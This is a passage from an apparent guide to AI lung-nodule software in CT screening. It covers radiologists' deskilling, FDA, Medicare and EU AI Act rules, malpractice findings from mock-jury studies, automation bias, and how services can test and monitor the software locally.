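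The argument that the software helps train radiologists depends on their improvement lasting when it is off. Trainees probably also need to know which of its marks were right. They learn little from a mark on a CT scan alone, but with a biopsy result or two years of follow-up, they can learn from both the software's successes and its mistakes.

A second argument is that software narrows the gap between junior and senior readers. In *Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia* (2023), a resident with about six months' experience of chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 alone and 0.85 with AI. A resident with more than two years' experience had an AUC of 0.87 without AI. The smaller gap helps patients only while the software is available and usually right, since less experienced readers are also easier to mislead. Software does not always narrow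 the gap, either. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps more often than their senior colleagues even without AI, and AI widened the difference from about 4 percentage points to 13.

Some skills may matter less in future. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and can then focus more on other tasks. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it with the use of calculators and autopilot. Budzyń and colleagues reply that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying, so the autopilot comparison also supports the opposite view.

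In lung screening, the best skill for radiologists to give up is measuring diameters by hand, because software usually measures more consistently than people do. They would still have to notice when the software's outline of a nodule includes a vessel. Searching for nodules and judging their type would be much harder to give up safely. The software would have to be more accurate than the service's radiologists, even on unusual nodules, and someone without those skills would still have to be able to discover its failures.

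### Measures to keep the skill

| Measure | What it is meant to protect | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided reading sessions | Search and judgement of nodule type | Proposed for colonoscopy. Sánchez reports no evaluation of its effect |
| Trainees record a category before seeing the output | Skills the trainee has yet to learn | Experiments tested accuracy on the same reading, with modest results, but not lasting skill |
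| Periodic test sets with known outcomes | Early warning of weaker unaided reading | Sánchez proposes unaided audits as a research question, not a ready standard |
| Teaching the software's typical errors | Independence from its mistakes | Partly. Ewals and colleagues' tutorial improved knowledge of the software, but its effect on unaided skill is unknown |
| A minimum number of unaided readings | Enough practice to maintain the skill | Practical advice, with no established number for lung CT |
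| Practice for outages | Ability to complete a report manually | Practical advice |

Patients can still benefit from the software in an unaided session if the radiologist writes a complete report first and reveals the output before signing it. This may be weaker practice than it appears, because Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Some sessions should therefore use old scans, with no software to check the answers afterwards.

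Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, writing in the same colonoscopy correspondence as van de Sande and colleagues, recommend structured assessments and periodic sessions without AI for trainees. In lung screening, a trainee could record the nodule's type, measurements and category before seeing the software's answer, then discuss any difference with a senior radiologist. Without that discussion, the trainee may assume that the software is right.

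*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) recommends a "sandbox" where staff can practise on the software's mistakes before they use it on patients. Its examples of false marks on X-rays include nipple shadows, the edge of a shoulder blade and vessels seen end-on. A practice set for lung CT should also include nodules that the software missed or assigned the wrong type.

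General teaching about AI may not be enough to protect doctors from its errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model on three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified suggestions. The trial had no group without the course, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

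Test sets, like reader studies, need far more cancers than ordinary screening provides. They should also include subsolid nodules, airway lesions and cases that the software gets wrong. Readers should not learn the answers if the service plans to reuse the scans.

A test set with more nodules is better at detecting a decline in skill. Suppose a radiologist normally finds 90% of the actionable nodules in such a set, and the service investigates anyone who misses at least 5 of 20. It would investigate about 4% of radiologists whose skill had not changed, but only 59% of those whose sensitivity had fallen to 75%. With 50 nodules and a threshold of at least 10 misses, the figures would be about 2% and 84%.

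A smaller loss is much harder to find. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 84%, the test with 50 nodules would detect the loss in only about 27% of affected radiologists. Combining results from ten radiologists would give the service a better chance of noticing a general decline, but it would not identify who needed help. After a failed test, the service should therefore retest the radiologist and talk with them before anyone concludes that they have lost a skill.

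A minimum reading volume is harder to justify with numbers. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study of trainees that put the practice needed for adequate adenoma detection at 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women. Those figures are for learning a different skill, and maintaining a skill may take less practice. A lung service could set a provisional minimum and adjust it based on test results. The minimum should count nodules of each type as well as scans, because scans without nodules give no practice in classifying them.

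Outages are less dangerous in lung screening than in colonoscopy, where the patient may already be on the table. Screening scans can usually wait a day or two, so a service can postpone those its radiologists do not feel able to read unaided. A longer outage, such as one caused by the cyber-attack that Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire mentions in the Science Media Centre reaction, would create a backlog. To prepare, each radiologist should practise a complete manual report, including finding the earlier scan, measuring both axes of a nodule and looking up the category without the form's automatic calculation.

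## Who must review the result and who answers for it

A radiologist's ability to read without the software helps patients only if a radiologist looks at the scan. American rules are based on the assumption that one does. The European Union's AI Act will require manufacturers to design high-risk software so that people can oversee it, but this duty won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Neither the American rules nor the Act guarantees the radiologist enough time to disagree with the software. A patient whose cancer goes unreported can still sue the radiologist, whether or not the software found it.

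### What FDA clearance permits

Companies usually bring nodule software to the American market through clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires them to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In May 2026 the agency cleared Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI, which marks and measures nodules of 4 mm or more on screening scans. According to the FDA (2026), the product is "intended to be used as concurrent reader to aid the radiologist", so the radiologist sees the marks while reading the scan. The clearance does not cover using the software without the original CT images or using it to distinguish benign nodules from malignant ones.

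Fujifilm's evidence came from a reader study in which 15 thoracic radiologists read 300 screening scans with and without the software. Their average AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.84, and they read each scan about 46 seconds faster. On its own, the software detected 78.3% of the nodules and made 0.76 false marks per scan. Three other radiologists had set the reference standard by majority decision.

These results concern nodules, so they cannot show whether radiologists would find more cancers or recall more healthy people. The 200 comparison scans contained no nodules, but harmless nodules cause most false positives in ordinary screening. Fujifilm also lacked data on race for just over half of the patients and listed only five as Black.

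Even the measurements need checking. The software gives a nodule's longest and shortest diameters on the horizontal slices, and these would not have shown the growth of the part-solid nodule in the earlier example.

Other products have different cleared uses. According to Innolitics (2026), a company that summarises FDA decisions, RevealAI-Lung is cleared to assess nodules of 6 to 15 mm found by chance, and its clearance excludes lung cancer screening. Innolitics describes AVIEW Lung Nodule CAD as a second reader for use after the radiologist's initial assessment, so a service that showed its marks from the start would depart from that order. *FDA Issues 510(k) Clearance for AI-Powered Lung Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports the clearance of eyonis LCS, which both detects and characterises nodules on screening scans. A buyer should therefore read the "indications for use" of the exact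 product and release on offer.

FDA clearance allows a company to market a product but does not determine how a hospital staffs its reading room. However, a service that let Synapse rule out scans on its own would be using it for a purpose the FDA has not cleared.

### What Medicare requires

CMS runs Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its coverage decision, *Lung Cancer Screening with Low Dose Computed Tomography (LDCT)* (2022), requires the radiologist who reads the scan to be certified by the American Board of Radiology or an equivalent organisation, or to be eligible for certification. The facility must use a "standardized lung nodule identification, classification, and reporting system". The American College of Radiology (2022) gives Lung-RADS as an example.

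The decision sets conditions for "the reading radiologist", though it does not mention software or explicitly require a radiologist to read every scan. Medicare excludes any preventive service that it does not specifically cover. A scan read only by software would have no reading radiologist, so a screening program should assume that Medicare will not pay for it unless CMS confirms otherwise in writing.

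Meeting the conditions is weak evidence that a scan was read well. In 2022 CMS stopped requiring radiologists to document continuing education and stopped requiring facilities to send their results to a registry, according to a summary by the American College of Radiology. A certified radiologist who glances at the images and accepts every proposed category could still meet the remaining conditions on readers.

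### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act treats most AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk, and the 2026 amendments did not change this, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The human oversight rule, *Article 14* in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies mainly to the manufacturer, who must enable the people overseeing the software to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The manufacturer must also enable them to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

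Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that matches the software's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It does not require a radiologist to read every scan, so it does not in itself prohibit prescreening. The Act's rule that two people must verify a result applies to remote biometric identification, not medicine.

The Act adds to the EU's medical device rules, and manufacturers must comply with both, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes. They can assess AI risks within the risk and quality management systems they already run for the device rules.

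The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems. For medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, the requirements now start on 2 December 2027.

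| Date | What it means for nodule software |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Hospitals and manufacturers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee a particular level |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because the device rules protect patients equally well. Article 14 is among those it can limit |
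| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk requirements, including Article 14, start to apply to medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if they were on the market before 2028 |

The amended text keeps the first of these duties on "providers and deployers", and a hospital that uses the software is a deployer. Cooley, however, says the duty has shifted towards the Commission and the member states.

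Software already on the market before August 2028 will generally stay outside the high-risk requirements until the manufacturer significantly changes its design. A private clinic could therefore buy an older product in 2029 that has none of the measures in Article 14. A public hospital should ask its lawyers whether it counts as a public authority, because the 2030 deadline would then apply. The rules may change again before then. Taylor Wessing reports that a proposed revision of the device rules would make those rules the main framework for medical AI.

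*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The experiments support this criticism. Radiologists' errors varied with how and when they saw the software's output, and doctors who had completed a course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately after wrong suggestions. A warning in the manual might make radiologists aware of automation bias without helping them catch a wrong category.

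Article 26 of the Act requires the organisation using the software to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It does not specify how much time a radiologist should have for each scan.

### England's screening programme

The EU Act does not apply to a British service whose software output is used only in Britain. Before buying software or changing who reads scans, a service in England needs to check the current edition of the national screening protocol to confirm who may report a scan, what software it must use to measure nodules, and whether software may ever remove a scan from the radiologist's list.

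*NHS launches trailblazing AI and robot pilot to spot lung cancer sooner*, an NHS England announcement from January 2026, describes a pilot that uses Optellum's risk score to help doctors decide which nodules need a biopsy. The patients already have suspected lung cancer, doctors take the tissue sample, and specialist teams confirm the diagnosis, so the pilot does not justify leaving scans unread. The announcement also includes plans to invite 1.4 million people for lung checks in the following year, an expansion that will increase the pressure on reading time.

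### The radiology societies on autonomous reading

In 2024, the American College of Radiology, the European Society of Radiology, and the Canadian, Australasian and North American radiology societies issued a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. The societies neither endorse autonomous reading nor rule it out. They discuss how to judge whether a tool is suitable for it, and warn that autonomous systems carry higher risks for patients and therefore need more assessment and monitoring.

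They also repeat a principle from 2019 that ultimate responsibility for AI stays with the people who design and operate it, which leaves open how designers and operators should divide that responsibility. Radiologists disagreed in a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, where 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful AI result and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

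The joint statement gives services reason to be cautious about prescreening but does not prohibit it. The societies also believe that patients should know when AI is in use. The case for telling participants is even stronger when no radiologist will read their scans.

### Blame for following the software and for overruling it

AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice claims across medicine, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% of claims in other specialties. The average payment in recent radiology cases was about $344,000.

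The law traditionally holds the clinician responsible, but the systematic review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes how AI has made the division of liability between clinicians, hospitals and developers less clear. The 2020 article *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that courts in the UK and Ireland had seemed reluctant to hold the developer of healthcare AI liable.

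Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with planted errors, tested how jurors might react. He, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public read two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either did or did not receive information about its error rates.

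The table shows the main results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient's side |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Half of the participants blamed the radiologist even when the software had made the same mistake, so agreement with the software was a weak defence. Radiologists fared much worse when they overruled software that was right, and the share of participants who blamed them was nearly 20 percentage points higher than when the case did not mention AI. The participants read short descriptions and, unlike a jury, did not hear experts or deliberate, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

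Telling jurors how often the software is wrong could matter a great deal in lung screening cases. In the earlier example with 10,000 scans, about 98% of the flagged scans contained no cancer, and jurors who knew this might judge a radiologist less harshly for dismissing a flag. A service that has measured the software's error rates in its own patients would be better able to explain a radiologist's decision in court.

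In a second experiment by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed what the AI had found. When the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, nearly 75% decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had reviewed it twice, 53% did, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Looking at the image again after a disagreement already makes sense clinically, and it might also protect the radiologist legally. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second review would help when the software has missed the abnormality too.

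Not all courts use juries, and German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed medical expert. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

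When the AI recommended standard care, the Americans gave the doctor an average rating of 5.45 for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. The German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31, so medical training did not remove the penalty for rejecting the advice. When the AI recommended non-standard care, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. But the confidence interval for the German physicians includes a difference of up to 0.67 points, almost as large as their difference for standard care.

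The experiment was about treatment, not reading scans, but it suggests how a court might treat a disputed category. A radiologist is probably in a weaker legal position after rejecting a proposal that follows Lung-RADS than after rejecting one that breaks its rules. In the earlier part-solid nodule case, the radiologist's short note would be good evidence that overruling the software followed Lung-RADS.

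All these experiments concerned harm that had already happened, and both mock-jury studies involved missed disease. None tested how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted a false mark and sent a healthy person for a biopsy. The known legal risk therefore gives radiologists a reason to accept positive output. Baird describes this incentive in Radiology Business: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Some readers in the aneurysm experiment felt obliged to follow up marks they doubted. If screening radiologists do the same because they fear lawsuits, patients will have extra scans for the software's false positives.

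Stored output could strengthen this incentive. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a missed lesion once someone has pointed it out to them. A box that the software drew around the lesion on the day of the scan would make it obvious to them. Deleting the output would be a poor solution because the service needs it to find out why the error happened.

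### When human review is only nominal

A rule that a radiologist must review the software's output protects patients only if the radiologist has the time, information and authority to disagree with it. A radiologist who lacks any of these is still answerable for the result they sign, but has little control over it.

Reading time is probably the first thing to be cut. In the 2025 simulation from Seoul, unaided reading averaged 164 seconds per scan, so a list of 40 scans would take about 110 minutes. If a manager expects the software to speed up reading and allows an hour for the list, the radiologist has 90 seconds per scan. That is unlikely to be enough to search the lungs, find the nodule on the earlier scan and measure it again. The five societies' statement warns that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or when there are too few of them to supervise the output. Such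 a shortage is also a common reason for buying the software.

To review the result, the radiologist needs the original images, the earlier scan, the software's outline of the nodule and the Lung-RADS version behind the proposed category. They also need to know what kinds of nodule the product tends to miss. They can check almost nothing about a risk score of 8 out of 10 if the software does not show how it calculated the score.

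A radiologist can lack authority even when the rules allow them to change a category. If accepting the software's proposal takes one click but changing it requires a written explanation and a call to a supervisor, radiologists with a long list will soon learn to correct only the most obvious errors. Recording the reason for a disagreement is still worthwhile, but the form should make it quick. Leaving the type and category fields empty also helps, because agreeing then takes nearly as much work as disagreeing.

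Meeting all three conditions would not make human review reliable, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment. Authority to overrule the software also doesn't help when it misses a cancer, because there is no mark to overrule. In the July 2026 mammography experiment, readers using AI missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed. Regulators and managers therefore cannot safely assume that a radiologist will catch the software's errors.

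### The case for a named reader

The readers in the mammography experiment still found some of the cancers that the software had missed. If nobody had read the images, none of those cancers would have been found. Imperfect review is a reason to improve the conditions for it, and removing the only person who looks at the scan would be an odd response.

A named reader also gives the patient a way to have errors corrected and seek redress. If a referring doctor doubts a report, the radiologist who signed it can review the images again, amend the category and recall the patient. The radiologist can also explain the decision to a court, and a licensing body can investigate it. Software can do none of this, so without a reader, an injured patient might have to prove that a software defect caused the harm. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that the opacity of AI systems makes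 causation harder to establish.

Patients may have recourse beyond the radiologist who read the scan. The five societies expect that the developer and the organisation that introduced the software may also be liable, and a hospital can review and correct a report without the original radiologist. But courts have little experience dividing liability this way, and a patient with a signed report at least knows whom to approach first.

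The named reader should not have to answer for everything. The radiologist should answer for the judgement on the scan, the hospital for the length of the list and how it sets up the software, and the manufacturer for product defects. A service can put this division into its reading policy and its contract with the vendor, although neither would stop a patient from suing the radiologist. It should also record each day's list and the time allowed for it, so that if a radiologist who had 90 seconds per scan misses a cancer, the record will show who set the schedule.

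## Testing the software locally and monitoring it in use

A hospital responsible for setting up nodule software needs to know how the software performs on the hospital's own scans. Local testing can reveal wrong settings, inaccurate nodule outlines and too many false positives before they affect patients. It is much less reliable for measuring missed cancers, because even a large service has only a few dozen cancers a year. Once the software is in use, a service must rely mainly on figures that change sooner, such as the share of screens that are positive, and on radiologists re-reading a sample of scans without the software.

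Most of the procedure below follows the five radiology societies' 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) has since announced that its Council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, which covers local testing, monitoring and rules for stopping use. ACR presents the parameter as an educational tool, not a legal standard of care.

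### Testing before use

The service should first write down what the software is for, which release it will use, which Lung-RADS version that release applies and when the radiologist will see the output. The five societies point out that a solution has no value if the site does not have the problem it solves. For example, nodule software will not shorten a backlog caused by a lack of scanner appointments.

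The societies also suggest asking how often each likely error will happen, whether anyone will notice it, whether they will correct it, and what happens to the patient if it is not corrected. Missed nodules are the hardest errors to notice, so the local test should concentrate on them.

The next step is to run the software on old scans from the service's own patients. A useful set might contain 100 cancers and 400 consecutive scans from people who had no lung cancer diagnosis in the following two years. The cancers should include interval cancers, because a test using only cancers that radiologists found at screening could not show whether the software finds the ones they miss. The vendor must not have used any of these scans to train the software.

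If the software puts 92 of the 100 cancers in category 3 or higher, its sensitivity is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 85% to 96%. If it also puts 80 of the 400 cancer-free scans there, 53% of its positive results in the test will be cancers. In ordinary screening, where perhaps 1% of people have cancer, only about 4% of its positive results would be cancers. Radiologists should know the 4% figure before they start using the software, or they may conclude within a week that it is broken.

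The five societies also recommend two exercises that need some caution. One is to calculate an "enhanced detection rate", the share of findings detected by the radiologist, the software or both. This rate is a best case, since it assumes that radiologists accept every correct mark and never miss a cancer because the software left it unmarked. The experiments on wrong output contradict both assumptions. The other exercise is to collect "WOW cases", in which the software found something impressive, to win radiologists over. Such cases may also encourage automation bias, so a service should show its radiologists at least as many of the software's failures.

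An overall result can hide a failure in one group. If the software finds 90% of actionable nodules on one scanner and 60% on another that performs a fifth of the scans, the average is 84%, which may look acceptable. ACR asks for local test scans from different manufacturers, models and protocols, with a range of image quality, including ultra-low-dose images where a site uses them. A lung service should also separate the results by nodule type, sex, body size and whether the person has emphysema. Few services have enough cancers to compare cancer detection across these groups, but they can compare how many nodules the software found and how many it outlined correctly.

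### The Quebec dataset as outside test material

Scans from elsewhere can supply nodules that are missing from a screening service's own scans. *LUCQUE* (Topalis, Lemaréchal and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of first screening scans from 1,678 people in Quebec, taken between June 2021 and November 2025. A radiologist outlined 1,776 nodules and 60 cysts and labelled them with features from Lung-RADS v2022. The scans stay on the Quebec platform, and users send their software there to analyse them. This protects patients' privacy and prevents developers from training on the test scans, but a hospital would need the vendor's cooperation to test a commercial product this way.

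Each scan comes in a sharper and a smoother reconstruction, so a buyer can check whether the software measures the same nodule differently when only the image processing changes. The dataset is less useful for other checks. Only 12 of the nodules are part-solid, so software that found all of them could still have a true sensitivity of about 76%. One scanner model produced 1,539 of the 1,678 scans, and a second produced the rest. Because these are first scans, they cannot be used to test growth measurement. The labels follow v2022, so a service using v2026 would have to check them.

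The reference standard is also uncertain. The screening radiologists put at least 1,450 of the scans in category 2 or higher, which normally means they saw a nodule. A radiologist with four years' experience, who did not know the original results, outlined a nodule or cyst on only 806. At least 644 scans therefore have a category that implies a finding but no matching outline. Many of these findings were probably tiny nodules, but software that marked them would appear to be making false marks. A buyer should check a sample of the "false" marks before counting them against the product.

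### Silent running and acceptance limits

In silent running, the software analyses each new scan but radiologists do not see its output. A service with 5,000 scans a year would collect about 1,250 in three months. Silent running is the best way to find technical faults, such as scans that never reach the software or a measurement taken from the wrong image series. It also gives the service a record of how its radiologists report without AI, which it cannot obtain after the software goes live.

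The service has to decide beforehand what to do if the silent software finds a cancer that the radiologist missed. One option is for a second radiologist to check every scan that the software puts in category 4B but the first radiologist signed off as negative. The Brazilian study by dos Santos and colleagues had only eight such scans among 779. The service keeps the original report for the comparison and issues the patient a corrected one if necessary.

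ACR recommends agreeing on the limits of acceptable performance before the evaluation begins. Otherwise, a service that has already paid for the software may find reasons to accept any result. The limits below are examples for a service with the test set described above, and neither the societies nor ACR prescribe them.

| What the service tests | Example limit | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
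| 100 cancers | At least 92 in category 3 or higher | The confidence interval then starts at 85% |
| 400 cancer-free scans | No more than 80 in category 3 or higher | The College expects about 15% of all screens to be positive, and radiologists can dismiss some false positives |
| 40 part-solid nodules, collected over several years | At least 36 labelled part-solid | A wrong type can change the category by two steps |
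| 1,250 scans in silent running | No more than 12 unprocessed | Radiologists may take a missing result for a negative one |

If the software fails only because it marks too many scans as positive, the service may be able to adjust its threshold. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, a 2026 framework, includes this step for sites that need it. The service should then repeat the test on different scans, because a threshold chosen using one set of scans will perform better on that set than on new patients.

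### What to count once the software is live

| Figure | What a change can reveal | When the service knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the software's category and the signed one, for each category | Software errors in one category, or radiologists who have stopped checking | Monthly |
| Radiologist raises the category | Nodules the software missed, mislabelled or measured too small | Monthly |
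| Radiologist lowers the category | False marks, or outlines that include a vessel or the chest wall | Monthly |
| Share of positive screens | More false positives, better detection or a change in the people screened | Monthly |
| Cancers per 100 positive screens | Whether additional positive screens include cancers | After 6 to 24 months |
| Interval cancers | Tumours that the radiologist, the software or both missed | After a year or more |
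| Reading time | Poor integration if it rises, careless reading if it falls sharply | Monthly |
| Unprocessed scans and outages | Faults in data transfer, or scans the software cannot handle | Daily |

The service should count first scans and repeat scans separately. First scans usually produce more positives, so the overall share of positive scans will fall as a programme matures, even if the software and the radiologists have not changed.

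Overrides are more informative when the form records whether the radiologist raised or lowered the category, and why. Suppose radiologists change the software's category on 8% of scans. If they mostly lower it from 4A to 3, usually because the software's outline includes a vessel, the software is causing extra work, but radiologists are correcting the error. If they mostly raise it because the software labelled part-solid nodules as solid, they are probably missing some of the same errors on other scans.

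A draft ACR practice parameter suggests using override rates to identify radiologists who may need training, as well as products that perform badly. A radiologist who reads 500 scans a year and overrides the software at the average rate of 8% would make about 40 changes, though chance alone could put the number anywhere from 28 to 52. A radiologist who makes only ten changes is worth talking to, and may be accepting wrong output or reading unusually simple scans.

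### Why high agreement can be a bad sign

Two services could have the same agreement rate, with the signed category matching the software's on 95% of scans, but different error rates in their signed reports. At the first, the software is wrong on 5% of scans and radiologists correct every error. At the second, the software is wrong on 15% and radiologists correct only a third of the errors, so 10% of scans have a wrong category in the signed report.

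Blinded re-reading can distinguish the two services. Each service takes a random sample of scans on which the report and the software agreed. A second radiologist reads them alongside the patient's earlier scans, but without seeing the software's output or the first report. In a sample of 200 scans, the second radiologist should find no errors at the first service and about 21 at the second.

Real results are less clear because radiologists disagree with one another even without software. If two unaided readers normally differ on 8% of scans, the second radiologist would disagree with about 16 of the 200 reports at the first service and about 34 at the second. The service needs to know the usual rate of disagreement to interpret these numbers, and it can measure that rate by re-reading scans from the silent period in the same way. A third radiologist should settle each disagreement without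 knowing which reading came first.

The service can use the same comparison to test directly for automation bias. It counts how many signed reports contain the software's error on scans where the software proved to be wrong. If radiologists made that error on 10% of such scans when working unaided during silent running, and now make it on 40% with the software's help, the software is probably misleading them.

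Re-reading 200 scans would take about nine hours at 164 seconds per scan, the average unaided reading time in the Seoul simulation. The sample would contain only about two cancers, too few to show how often cancers are missed, so the audit would measure wrong categories and missed nodules. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes a similar audit for X-rays that the software reports as normal without a radiologist, in which radiologists would report a random selection of them.

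### Why one year of cancers is not enough

If a service scans 5,000 people a year and 1% of them have lung cancer, there are 50 cancers to find. If screening finds 45, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 96%. If it finds 40 out of 50 the following year, its sensitivity is 80%, with an interval from 67% to 89%. The number of missed cancers has doubled from five to ten, but the intervals overlap widely. Even if the underlying sensitivity had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one comparison out of six.

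The service would need about 200 cancers from before the change and 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Collecting them would take four years of screening before the change and four after, by which time the vendor would probably have replaced the software several times.

Tracking the number of cancers per positive screen would not reveal a problem much sooner. If 15% of the 5,000 scans are positive and 45 of those people have cancer, there are 6 cancers per 100 positive screens. If the share of positives rose by as much as it did in the Seoul trial and radiologists still found 45 cancers, the rate would fall to about 4 per 100. One year of data would not reliably establish that difference either.

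A service should investigate each missed cancer individually. For every interval cancer, a radiologist can check the previous scan and the stored software output to see whether the tumour was visible, whether the software marked it and whether someone dismissed the mark. Five such reviews are too few to estimate the software's sensitivity precisely, but if three of them found tumours in airway walls that the software never marked, radiologists would have good reason to change how they search scans.

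### Pooling results in registries

Twenty services of this size would have 1,000 cancers a year between them, so they would accumulate 200 in about ten weeks of scanning, although the results would have to wait for interval cancers to appear. The services would need to record the software product, version and settings for every scan. Pooled results could also hide a software failure caused by an unusual scanner at one hospital, so each site still needs its own checks.

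The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs two relevant registries. One of them, the Lung Cancer Screening Registry, gives sites feedback on their screening results, and the ACR planned to extend it in late 2025 to nodules found by chance. Medicare no longer requires sites to take part. The registry can show that a site's results are unusual, but the site must then find out whether the software, the radiologists or the patients account for them.

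The other registry, Assess-AI, monitors the software itself. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model extracts the findings from each radiology report, and the registry compares them with the AI result and with figures from other sites. The twelve uses ACR lists include bleeding in the brain and collapsed lungs but not lung nodules. Before paying for membership, a screening service should ask whether it can submit nodule results.

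Even for the uses it supports, Assess-AI measures agreement between the software and the report, which has the weakness described above. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, explain how sites can examine cases where the two differ. But if a radiologist has accepted a wrong result, the two agree and nobody examines the case. Coombs and Nierengarten work for the College, which charges for the registry.

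The same article describes ARCH-AI, a College programme that recognises sites with good AI practices, including local testing and monitoring. Sites attest that they meet the criteria, so recognition is evidence that a site has these practices in place, but not that its software is accurate.

### Figures that give an earlier warning

A service can detect a large change within weeks by tracking its share of positive screens. At 5,000 scans a year, it reads about 417 a month. If 15% are normally positive, it will average about 62 positive screens a month, and chance alone will almost never move that count below 41 or above 84. If the true share rose by 6.6 percentage points, as in the Seoul trial, the average would rise to about 90 a month, and the first month's count would exceed 84 about three times out of four.

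Statistical process control is a monitoring method that comes from manufacturing. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes a proposal to use it for medical software. A monthly result outside the control limits is a reason to investigate, since the cause could be the software, a new radiologist or a recruitment drive among older smokers.

The software's proposals can help identify the cause. If the software proposes category 3 more often and radiologists lower more categories than before, the radiologists are probably correcting a new fault. If the signed categories rise too, either the patients have changed or the radiologists are accepting faulty proposals. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, recommends tracking such shifts in predicted risk and input data when diagnoses are not yet available.

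A service can also run the same 200 archived scans through the software every month. An unchanged version should normally give the same results, so even one changed category suggests that someone has altered the software or its settings. This test involves no patients and takes little of the radiologists' time, but it cannot reveal a problem with a new scanner, because the images never change.

### When to test again

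The five societies describe a breast screening site where an update to a commercial product substantially changed the recall rate. The site had to reset the decision threshold to keep accuracy acceptable. Sites therefore cannot rely only on a vendor's assurance that a new release is better.

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New software release | Run the archived test set through both releases and examine every scan whose category changes |
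| New scanner, dose setting or image reconstruction | Run the software silently on the first scans, then check its outlines, measurements and unprocessed scans |
| Move to Lung-RADS v2026 | Test nodules just below each threshold and nodules that have grown slightly, and confirm that the report form uses the same version |
| Different eligibility rules | Compare accuracy and the share of positives in the newly eligible group |
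| A monthly figure outside its limits, or several similar overrides | Review the cases, then re-test the part of the software that seems to be at fault |
| A year since the last test | Use a new set of recent scans |

The societies are inconsistent about annual testing. In one passage they ask sites to re-evaluate every product's performance at least once a year, but in another they ask sites only to reconsider each year whether they need to do so. The stricter version is safer because scanners and patients can change gradually, with no single event to prompt a test.

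The ACR also asks for further user training after every change of version or intended use. A radiologist who has learned that the old release misses nodules near the pleura, for example, needs to know whether the new one does too.

### Who can switch it off, and how to report a failure

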